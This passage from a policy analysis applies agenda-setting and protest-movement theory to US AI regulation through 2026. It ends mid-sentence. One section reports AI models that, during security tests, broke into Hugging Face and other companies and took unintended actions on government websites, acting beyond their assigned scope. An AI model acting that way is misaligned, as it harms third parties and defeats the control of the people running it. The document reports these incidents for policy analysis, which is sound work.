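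The theory has two halves: attention and institutional friction, the effort it takes to turn a demand into a decision. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates friction with Social Security, the federal pension programme. After 1939 the programme was small. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked Congress to expand it, commissions recommended reform, and members introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two very minor adjustments over the decade. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered far more people.

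Their comparison is with earthquakes. Friction holds the earth's plates together while pressure builds up, so there are a great many tiny tremors, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than one would expect. In politics the friction comes from having to get agreement, and it increases at every step: discussing an issue is easier than holding a hearing on it, and a hearing is easier than a vote in both chambers. In a simple version of their model, the response is

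R = βS − C

where S is the strength of the signal from outside, β the benefit of acting on it and C the cost of acting. While βS is smaller than C, nothing happens.

If this is right, changes in policy should have an unusual statistical shape, which researchers measure with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

Here x is each change and μ is the average change. Raising the difference between them to the fourth power gives extreme changes much more weight. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the amount above that is excess kurtosis.

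In an imaginary budget of 100 lines, 49 rise by 1% in one year, 49 fall by 1%, one rises by 20% and one falls by 20%. The average squared change is 8.98 and the average fourth power is about 3,201, so the kurtosis is 3,201 ÷ 8.98², or about 40. On a bell curve with the same spread, a change as large as 20% would occur less than once in ten billion draws, compared with twice in 100 here.

Jones and colleagues calculated the figure for actual American data. The budget series covers yearly inflation-adjusted changes in the money Congress authorised from 1947 to 2000.

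| What changes from year to year, election to election or day to day | Kurtosis | Excess over a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| House election results | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Dow Jones share index | 7.63 | 4.63 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 | 6.75 |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | 10.18 | 7.18 |
| Statutes | 23.81 | 20.81 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 26.28 |
| Congressional budget authority | 85.29 | 82.29 |

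Every series has more very large changes than a bell curve would, and the series that need the most agreement generally have the most. The pattern also appears outside the United States. Baumgartner (2009) reports that in each country studied, kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme changes are, rises with how hard it is to make a decision. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) links differences between countries' budget patterns to their formal institutions.

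The ordering is rough, though. Hearings are jumpier than statutes, even though a hearing is much easier to arrange than a law is to pass. Kurtosis is also so sensitive to extreme values that Jones and colleagues left out changes above 1,000%. Only the budget figures measure the size of government action. The series for statutes and executive orders count how many appeared on each topic, so they show that lawmaking comes in bursts but not that any particular law was large.

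A president can act alone, so public attention to AI leads to executive orders more easily than to statutes. After ChatGPT's release, and again in 2026, the federal government responded with orders and voluntary commitments but passed no frontier AI statute, as we would expect if legislation faces more friction. States may face less friction, and they have moved in smaller steps, from California's 2025 publication and reporting rules to the outside audits that Illinois added in 2026.

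The theory can't predict when policy will change. Geologists know roughly how many earthquakes of each size to expect but can't say when the next big one will come, and Jones and colleagues accept a similar limit for policy. The theory is also hard to refute from a single issue, because it is consistent with both a quiet decade and a sudden law.

### When an accident changes policy

Accidents are the obvious candidate for causing a jump in attention. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He narrowed Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event", which also covered symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He says "potential"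 because nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until its effects appear, and he allowed two years for that.

When the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time, it is hard to contain because people who would rather keep the issue quiet get no head start. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate discussion in their field, and that interest groups then try to either widen the issue or contain it.

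An event alone is not enough to produce a law. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland examines four other conditions: media attention, importance to a large part of the public, advocacy groups already working on the issue, and policy ideas that existed before the disaster. He also separates changes in how people understand the problem from changes in laws and regulations and changes in political alliances. An event can easily change people's understanding and political alliances without changing any law or regulation.

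Birkland's early work assumed that a disaster teaches people what the real problem is, but *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference draft, calls that view incomplete at best. Large events turn into symbols, and each side gives them the meaning that suits its aims. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 restarted arguments about nuclear power in Europe and the United States, and different countries drew different conclusions from it. Birkland now writes that no event is guaranteed to change policy. In his account, advocates hurry to attach their remedy to the event while alarm is high, and opponents slow things down until people start asking what the remedy would cost, which is Downs's third stage.

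Case studies give mixed answers about how often disasters change policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries together in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. Under a United Nations agreement, governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and risk assessment. The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015. They then checked whether the change was larger where disasters in the first period had been more frequent or severe than was normal for that country. They measured severity by deaths, people affected and economic losses, and defined "normal" in four ways, using baselines of 10 to 40 years.

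The study found no sign that disasters improved policy. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and controlling for income, starting scores and type of hazard made little difference. More frequent disasters weren't linked to better policy either, which counts against the idea that repeated disasters gradually wear down resistance.

The same data show why case studies can mislead. Sixty-three countries reported improvement, six no change and 17 a decline. (The published counts add up to 86, one more than the sample.) Since roughly three-quarters of countries improved anyway, someone who studied only countries hit by disasters would probably have found improvement in most of them and credited the disasters.

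The study has weaknesses as a guide to AI. Governments graded themselves, and a general score for disaster planning can fail to reflect a large reform in another area. Japan and Chile both suffered economic losses far above their 30-year averages. Chile reported the second-largest improvement in the sample, while Japan reported none, even though it created a new nuclear regulator in 2012 after Fukushima. Floods and earthquakes are also familiar, and most governments had policies for them long before 2007. A new kind of accident in a field with few rules might have more effect. Even so, the result makes it sensible to start by treating a serious incident alone as weak evidence that a law is coming.

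### Whether the public leads Congress

Downs and Birkland both give public attention a large role in policymaking. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether it influenced Congress on AI between 2017 and 2019. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify three ways of framing AI: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries.

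Schiff then compared the series week by week, using regression models that account for the usual similarity between one week's tweets and the last week's. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a fairly typical swing), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, 22% above their baseline. The effect of congressional tweeting on the public was about 2%. Since same-week figures can't show who went first, he also ran a model with two weeks of delay that included all three groups. The public led Congress in that model too, and public tweets accounted for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention.

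The result changed with the framing:

| Framing | Rise in congressional tweets | Chance of a result this large if there were no link |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 73.3% |

Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence over attention to AI ethics. Yet ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while among the public its share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members must have picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from experts, advocacy groups or each other.

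The 13% estimate for ethics is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or as large as innovation's. People who use the hashtag #AI are not a cross-section of voters, and Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause. The study period also ends three years before ChatGPT, when AI safety was much less prominent as a separate way of framing the issue. Tweeting also takes politicians very little effort. The study supports the modest claim that public interest in AI can get members of Congress talking, but it does not show whether they go on to legislate.

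### The incidents of 2026

The year's first jump in attention came in April 2026, when Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but any gain in finding them was unclear. The announcement was closer to one of Kingdon's indicators. It doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it harmed nobody and Anthropic chose the date.

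The July incident fits Birkland's account better. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, revealed that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had reached some of its internal data and credentials. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had carried out the attack during a security test, according to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon*. On 29 July Modal Labs said that OpenAI's model had also exploited a customer's vulnerable code on its platform. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September, and Meta reported one. On 9 October Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

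Even these events don't fully fit Birkland's definition, because they weren't visible to everyone the way an oil spill is. The public mostly learned of the break-ins when the companies responsible chose to disclose them, and OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Companies with that much control over the news can spread it out or release it with their own explanation and remedy.

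Officials reacted quickly. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on the first bill two days after OpenAI's statement. The main responses to the incidents, and the rules adopted in the same months, were these:

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Did it create a binding rule? |
|---|---|---|
| By 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran propose the AI Kill Switch Act | No |
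| 29 July | Representative Greg Casar calls for public hearings with AI chief executives | No |
| 10 August | Casar and 18 other House Democrats ask the Speaker to schedule them; Senator Bernie Sanders asks three companies to pause development | No |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley announces an investigation of OpenAI | No |
| By mid-September | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, in one state |
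| 15 September | Ten House members from both parties ask their leaders to take up AI legislation | No |
| 29 September | Company leaders sign the White House accord | No, voluntary |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | No, existing powers |

California's two laws are the only binding rules in the table. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and that AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, well over a year before the break-ins, so the summer's news can't have prompted them, though it may have helped them through their final votes. Illinois's SB 315 became law ten days before Hugging Face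 disclosed anything.

Birkland's conditions were largely in place in Washington too. The story had heavy coverage, and groups such as Public Citizen were already campaigning. The policy ideas were older than the event. California's SB 1047 had included a kill switch in 2024, and Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026, a month before the event. The speed with which Lieu and Moran proposed their bill suggests that they had most of it ready. It is less certain how much ordinary voters cared.

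Congress nevertheless passed nothing. The list of conditions leaves out the House Speaker, who controls the calendar, and the president, who can veto bills. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes the Speaker, Mike Johnson, saying on 13 September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write rules for AI. The next day President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Johnson then cancelled the last day of votes before the election recess, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

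The events were also ambiguous in the way Birkland came to expect. Lieu treated the hack as proof that the government needs power to switch models off. Casar saw possible corporate negligence, and Sanders wanted to stop development. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reported calls for different ways of testing models. People even disputed the word "rogue". Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* cites experts who point out that the model was carrying out an assigned task that involved exploiting vulnerabilities, but in the wrong place. A politician who thinks a machine disobeyed will want a different law from one who thinks a company ran a careless test.

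Official activity clustered in the days after OpenAI's statement and again in the second week of September, nearly two months later. Repeated disclosures can explain part of this, but the immediate cause of the September burst was researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse cites reporting that his resignation was the main reason for talks on a safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the most senior bipartisan effort of the autumn.

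Birkland would not count a resignation as a focusing event because it damages no systems and harms nobody, but it could qualify under Kingdon's looser definition. The summer's hacking may have made Coxon's warning believable, and without the hacking the senators might have ignored a departing employee. The record isn't detailed enough to separate the effects of the hacking from those of the resignation. But if a single resignation can prompt as much of a response as a series of break-ins, the size of an incident is a poor predictor of how strongly policymakers will respond.

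### Will warning shots produce regulation?

People who work on AI safety often call a harmful but survivable incident a "warning shot". The ten House members used the phrase in their September letter and added that Congress "may not receive another". In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, Carson (2026) also urged Congress to act before it was too late. The article appeared on 17 September, the day of the cancelled votes.

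Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect strict and costly rules to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. The argument is that frontier AI's dangers are abstract, the companies are rich, and bills are hard to pass in Congress, so something has to make the danger concrete and give lawmakers more to lose by doing nothing. The incidents of 2026 did the first of these while causing little actual harm.

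There are three main arguments against expecting repeated AI incidents to lead to new regulation. Nohrstedt and colleagues found that neither more frequent nor more severe disasters improved policy, so there is little reason to assume that warning shots have a cumulative effect. A run of incidents with no deaths may also teach people that they can live with AI break-ins. Finally, officials may decide that they already have the legal tools they need. Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to hold developers liable under the existing computer fraud law, through the Federal Trade Commission or under new legislation. The Commission's subpoenas use its existing powers, and if they lead to penalties, some members of Congress will conclude that the problem has been dealt with. Kingdon gives this as one reason why policy windows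 close.

Mengesha takes a different view from both. People working on nuclear safety and pandemic planning built their emergency systems over decades, partly by learning from failures, but Mengesha argues that AI failures could be too large and too fast for that approach. Companies and agencies would be having the important conversations for the first time during a crisis. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. The proposal fits Birkland's finding about ideas that exist before the disaster. It also addresses a danger that Nohrstedt and colleagues mention, that pressure to "do something" leads to hasty and disproportionate rules.

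People disagree about whether warning shots work partly because they define success differently. The events of 2026 have already proved the optimists right if a warning shot only has to produce hearings, letters and voluntary promises. But there is no clear case yet of one producing a binding rule that would not otherwise exist. California and Illinois had their bills under way before the July incidents. This suggests that state legislators with a finished bill and a willing governor may not need a warning shot, and that one may not be enough in Washington, where legislators have neither an agreed text nor a willing president.

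It is harder to tell whether a larger incident would bring more reform. Nobody died in the 2026 incidents, and people who believe in warning shots can reasonably argue that a power cut or hospital shutdown caused by an AI agent would have a greater effect. The disaster data are evidence against a simple rule that more damage brings more reform, but they include no close parallel to a new technology attacking infrastructure on its own.

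The Social Security reformers failed for a decade before they got almost everything they wanted, so a few months without a federal law prove little. But any number of failures can be excused by saying that pressure is building, and Birkland's two years offer a fairer deadline. Counted from OpenAI's statement, they end in July 2028, and a new Congress will be in office for most of that time. If Congress still has no frontier safety law by then, despite further incidents and committee leaders who want one, the claim that warning shots bring federal regulation will be much harder to defend. If it passes one, the question will be whether its supporters were already close to a majority before the next incident.

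## Protest movements and the political opportunity structure

Downs and Birkland treat the public mainly as an audience whose interest rises after an event and then falls. Sociologists of protest instead study people who organise because ordinary politics isn't giving them what they want. Their main concept is the "political opportunity structure", the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to organise and win. If a movement can open a policy window by itself, advocates of frontier AI rules don't have to wait for an accident or an election.

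### Open and closed systems

The political scientist Peter Eisinger introduced the idea of a political opportunity structure in a 1973 study of American cities. An earlier version, *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger 1972), set out two hypotheses. The first was that people protest because officials shut them out, so the most closed cities should have the most protest. The second was that protest peaks in cities between the closed and open extremes, where officials have begun to respond but more slowly than people now expect. On this view, people in very closed cities stay at home because they expect punishment or failure, and people in very open ones can get results by ordinary means.

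Eisinger's team read six months of local newspapers from 1968 for 43 cities and found 120 protests aimed at city government. He left out riots because he thought they were more a response to national events than to local politics. Cities with a lot of protest were open in some ways and closed in others. Of the cities with elected mayors, who have to please voters, 65% had three or more protests, compared with 31% of the cities run by appointed managers. Black residents also protested more where they held a fairer share of council seats. But protest was more common in cities where fewer people worked as managers, owners or officials, which Eisinger took as a sign that few residents had the status and skills that bring influence.

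This is better evidence against the first hypothesis than for the curve. The correlations are modest (form of government alone accounts for about 12% of the variation), and a correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Police recruitment is the clearest hint of a curve. Three or more protests occurred in 24% of cities where minorities made up at most 5% of the police, in 67% where they made up 6–10%, and in 33% where they made up more, but the last group had only six cities. The theory is also about cities opening up over time, which a six-month snapshot can't show.

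Doug McAdam's 1982 history of the US civil rights movement did follow change over time. He credited the movement's rise partly to the collapse of the cotton economy, black migration and voting, and a fall in lynchings. Sidney Tarrow turned this kind of history into a general list, which he and McAdam both revised over the years. The usual dimensions are:

- **Access:** how many ways outsiders have to put a demand to someone who can decide it.
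- **Shifting alignments:** whether parties and voting blocs are changing, so that politicians need new supporters.
- **Divided elites:** whether powerful people disagree with each other in public.
- **Allies:** whether anyone with influence will take up the movement's cause.
- **Repression:** how able and willing the authorities are to punish protest.

### Blocking and building

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared movements against nuclear power in four democracies. Their members and opponents were much alike, so he looked to the political systems to explain why the movements behaved differently and had different effects. He separated how open a system is to new demands from how capable it is of carrying out a policy:

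| | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity to carry out policy** | Sweden | France |
| **Weak capacity** | United States | West Germany |

Activists in the open systems mostly lobbied, petitioned, sued and campaigned in elections. Those in the closed systems relied more on confrontation, although West Germans also used the courts. State capacity affected what activists achieved. American activists had many places to object and could make nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build, but they couldn't get the federal government to adopt a clear new policy. Lawsuits also had limits, since no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

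With one country in each cell, almost any other difference between the four countries could explain the results equally well. Kitschelt considered one rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when their other energy companies are weak. This fits France and the United States but not Sweden or West Germany, which had weak energy industries and retreated from nuclear power anyway. A later study of 18 countries, *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, found that public opinion, elite conflict and institutions all affected nuclear programmes, but which of them mattered depended on the movement's goal. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* argues that neither a critical public nor sizeable protests were enough to change policy.

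In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi distinguishes "reactive" success, where a movement prevents something it dislikes, from "proactive" success, where it gets something new. Federalism, separate branches of government and popular votes make a state weak in Kriesi's sense, because they give outsiders many chances to stop a decision. They also make it hard for the government to do anything new for a movement. Kriesi expects proactive success to be rare everywhere, because a strong state can deliver it but can also refuse.

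The United States has all three features, so American movements should find it easier to block a data centre than to win a federal law on model safety. Opponents of preemption also have an easier task than advocates of a new safety law, because they only have to stop a bill. The Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws fits this, though much more than protest contributed to the lopsided vote.

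### Opportunity for what?

Protest movements may find it easier to recruit when the laws they want are less likely to pass. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004) gives the example of the American movement against nuclear weapons, which drew its largest support when government policy was most hostile and activists had the least chance of changing it. Trump's dismissal of an AI takeover as a "hoax" could likewise help AI safety groups recruit while making a federal statute less likely.

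Meyer and Minkoff tested the distinction between structural conditions and signals on the civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. For each year, they counted protests and newly founded organisations, and used the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights as a measure of policy. They then compared these with structural conditions, including voter registration, election results and the major laws of the 1960s, and with signals that activists could read as encouragement, such as press coverage or a mention in the president's annual address.

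Different conditions predicted each outcome, although protest, new organisations and the budget were all higher under Democratic presidents. The budget was larger by about $1.2 million a year, compared with an average of $7.8 million. Protest fell as civil rights funding grew, and was about 15% lower for each additional black member of Congress. Meyer and Minkoff suggest that success drew people into conventional politics. The budget also rose in years with more protest and after the laws of the 1960s, but none of the signals predicted it.

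These results rest on only 31 yearly observations, and a small commission's budget is a narrow measure of civil rights policy. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) studied a longer period in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* and found that divided government created opportunities for protest. The United States will have divided government from January 2027, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. This evidence suggests that AI protest may grow, but the president's veto power would still make a statute difficult to pass.

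Critics object that the concept can absorb almost any fact about a movement's surroundings. William Gamson and Meyer themselves warned in 1996 that it might become a "sponge". Goodwin and Jasper, in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, argue that scholars had applied it to many unrelated causes and relied too heavily on structure. A researcher can nearly always find some opening that came before a movement grew, so the theory shares the main weakness of Kingdon's model.

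Goodwin and Jasper edited *Contention in Context* (2012) to test the theory against case studies of individual movements, and in the last chapter Goodwin examined fifty cases. Expanding opportunities helped explain some of these movements, but many others arose without them. The dimensions are therefore more useful as a checklist to fill in beforehand than as a law about when people protest.

### Companies as targets

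Political opportunity theory assumes that a movement is trying to influence a government, but AI protesters often demonstrate outside company offices instead. Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* extends the theory to such cases by studying the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. It defines an "industry opportunity structure" as the set of economic, organisational and cultural features that make an industry easier or harder for a movement to influence. These include how fiercely companies compete, what they sell and who stands between them and the customer.

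In Europe, seed companies depended on supermarkets to sell food made from their crops to the public. The supermarkets competed for the same shoppers, relied on their reputations and could switch to other ingredients at little cost. Activists could therefore put pressure on the supermarkets without having to persuade Monsanto, the American company that dominated the seed business. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients, and other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed by the spring of 1999. Companies that could no longer sell GM crops had much less reason to fight for permission to grow them.

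Governments were restricting GM crops at the same time. Starting in 1997, before the supermarkets acted, several European countries banned GM crops that had been approved. In June 1999 five of them refused to accept any new approvals, beginning a moratorium across the European Union that lasted several years. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The supermarket campaign reinforced this change but can't have started it.

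Protest also affected decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement made investment in biotechnology look more uncertain. Some companies shifted money away from projects in Germany and others didn't, depending on how they made decisions.

People who want to slow AI development have drawn several lessons from the GM case. The most encouraging is that the protests were often small, yet a few activists in costume could get press coverage. The events that turned the public against GM crops also had little to do with the crops themselves. Mad cow disease became a major scare in March 1996, just as GM crops were arriving, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. British opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999. An AI movement might similarly gain from an event that isn't a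 safety failure, such as mass redundancies.

The lessons about allies and industry structure are less encouraging. GM opponents had Green parties as allies in several European governments, whereas supporters of an AI pause have had individual politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders. European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM food, but many people use chatbots every week. AI companies sell directly to users and businesses, so campaigners have no supermarkets to pressure. Boycotts also work badly against products people use for free and companies that investors will fund through years of losses.

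Other parts of the AI industry are more exposed to pressure. Skilled staff are hard to replace, and in 2018 Google announced that it wouldn't renew a military AI contract after about 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project. AI companies also need land, electricity and planning permission for their data centres, often from a small town. In Schurman's terms, data centres are probably AI's closest equivalent to the supermarket, because people outside the industry can refuse them.

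### PauseAI and its neighbours

PauseAI, the best-known AI safety protest group, began in 2023 and campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models. It has separate American and British branches. It accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons, but forbids illegal action. Stop AI is more confrontational. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office.

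AI safety protests draw small crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco march in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million.

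The model doesn't explain the small crowds very well. Access to Congress is partly open, company leaders disagree in public, and the authorities tolerate peaceful marches. These conditions are close to the mix in which Eisinger expected the most protest. A widely felt grievance seems to be missing. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Opportunity theory largely leaves out what people are angry about, which may be its biggest weakness here.

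Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a disagreement between activists who favour quiet work with officials and companies and those who want a broad movement like the one on climate. The quiet approach helped to produce Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Security Institute, but Trump cancelled the order. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a popular movement, fears that a coalition would take up bad proposals and that legislators would then drop extreme risks from the final bill. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. Leicht's worry is reasonable, but a cause that the public ranks last has little bargaining power on its own.

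Violence is a further risk. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Eisinger had argued that protest works partly through an unspoken fear of disorder, and that once the threat is explicit, the authorities can discuss the protesters' methods instead of their demands. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, has found that a radical group can sometimes help moderates, as when Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades drew attention to home insulation. But blocking roads is much less extreme than trying to burn down someone's house.

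### The data-centre votes

Local campaigns against data centres have been much more successful. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. By early August 2026, more than 145 projects had been delayed or cancelled nationwide, according to S&P Global figures in Betz (2026), *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

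Some towns let residents vote. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring a public vote on large tax-supported developments. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 86% to 14% in June to ban data centres (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). The ban's organisers hoped other cities would copy them (Baustin, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, 2026).

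On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. News reports gave different totals for how many went against data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) cited an early tally of at least 33, and the *Washington Post* counted at least 38 jurisdictions, some of which had more than one measure. The most complete count comes from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, where Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, gives the result as 40 out of 41:

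| What voters did on 3 November 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved a rule on zoning, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step that would have helped a project | 6 |
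| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Only five of the 41 measures were full bans, so The New Republic's headline is wrong. Nine of the 40 results against data centres had no legal force, and just over half of the measures were in Ohio. For the whole year, Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits, with three more due in December.

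The figure of 40 out of 41 does not measure national opinion, because opponents gather signatures where they expect to win, and a town with a popular data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Still, it agrees with polls such as an August 2026 Heatmap survey, which found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. The opposition is also bipartisan. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had already listed the Republican senator Josh Hawley among the critics.

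Access to a ballot made a large difference, as the opportunity model predicts. Opponents of a project in Independence, Missouri, never got a vote because a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives weren't subject to a referendum. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out legal descriptions of the land. Residents in both places were angry too, but they had no measure to vote on. Where residents did vote, opponents nearly always won, while the protesters Eisinger studied, who had to persuade officials, got concessions 15% of the time.

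### Does the anger carry over to model safety?

Frontier safety advocates face a different set of opportunities from data-centre opponents:

| Dimension | A frontier safety law in Congress | A local limit on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Leaders and committee chairs control the agenda; no national referendum | Council meetings and, in some places, a binding vote |
| Alignments | Control of Congress changes in January 2027 | Opposition in both parties |
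| Divided elites | Company leaders, Congress and the president disagree | Some officials want the tax revenue, others fear the voters |
| Allies | Individual members, with no agreed bill | Local officials and several candidates for governor |
| Repression | Little against peaceful protest | Little, though clerks and courts stop some petitions |
| What winning requires | A new federal programme | Stopping a project |

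The last row is probably the most important, although it isn't one of the standard dimensions. A town that refuses a data centre succeeds if nobody builds it, whereas a safety law needs tests, auditors and an agency able to judge the results, and 60 senators have to agree on all of it.

The 41 ballot measures show no sign of interest in model safety. None would have required a developer to test a model or report an incident. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that voters cared about electricity, the size of data centres, public involvement, tax deals and the pace of approvals. Many measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts of power demand, and state law often protects projects that already have permission. The limits may help the largest companies, because existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build.

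Stricter siting rules for data centers could slow frontier development if enough places adopted them, because training the largest models takes a lot of computing power. But a company that is denied a site in Ohio can try another state, and a delay doesn't make the next model safer.

The two movements also want different things. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between communities fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence. Some safety advocates think data-centre opponents are wrong about water use. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extreme AI risks to the public, wants to recruit them anyway and calls such issues "side roads" to the main one. He may be right, but nobody has yet shown that people who join a campaign over electricity bills go on to support rules for frontier models.

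Politicians are more likely than protesters to link opposition to data centres with AI safety regulation. Hawley has criticised data centres, co-written a licensing plan for AI and investigated OpenAI. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centres. Other officials may now fear losing their seats over AI, which hardly any did in 2023. But Hinojosa's voters had many reasons to choose her, and politicians who fear public anger over data centres can respond with a bill that covers only data centres. In that case, the backlash would use up time and goodwill that a safety bill needs.

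Protest movements opened none of the first four test cases. The first AI safety protests took place in May 2023, the month Altman testified to the Senate, when officials were already paying attention. State legislators started SB 1047 and the later state laws. Company disclosures, Coxon's resignation and a July letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees drove the events of summer and autumn 2026. Those employees were insiders, not the excluded groups that the theory describes. In March 2026, marchers asked chief executives to promise a pause if their rivals did the same. Several of those executives called for a slowdown in September, but there is no good evidence that the march prompted their call.

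The fifth case is less clear. Anger about data centres was part of the November election, but AI and data centres ranked last of five issues in an election-day poll. The backlash may have added to the Democrats' gains without being necessary for them. To check whether it carries over to frontier AI regulation, researchers could compare how often members of the new Congress from districts with data-centre fights sponsor frontier safety bills in 2027 with how often similar members from other districts do. If the first group does so no more often, the ballot measures will have been a victory only on land and electricity use.

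## Openings created by AI companies

Protesters had demanded a slowdown in AI development since 2023, often outside company offices. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and the heads of three other AI companies agreed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Two days later, according to WLRN, President Trump asked when anyone had seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

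Trump's question was sarcastic, but it is a good one. Companies ask for regulation fairly often, and political scientists have several explanations, many of them from climate policy.

### Why a company would want rules

A rule that costs every company something can still make one of them richer, if it costs the competition more. The political scientist Amanda Kennard worked this out for climate policy with a model of two firms that sell the same product. The first firm's profit is

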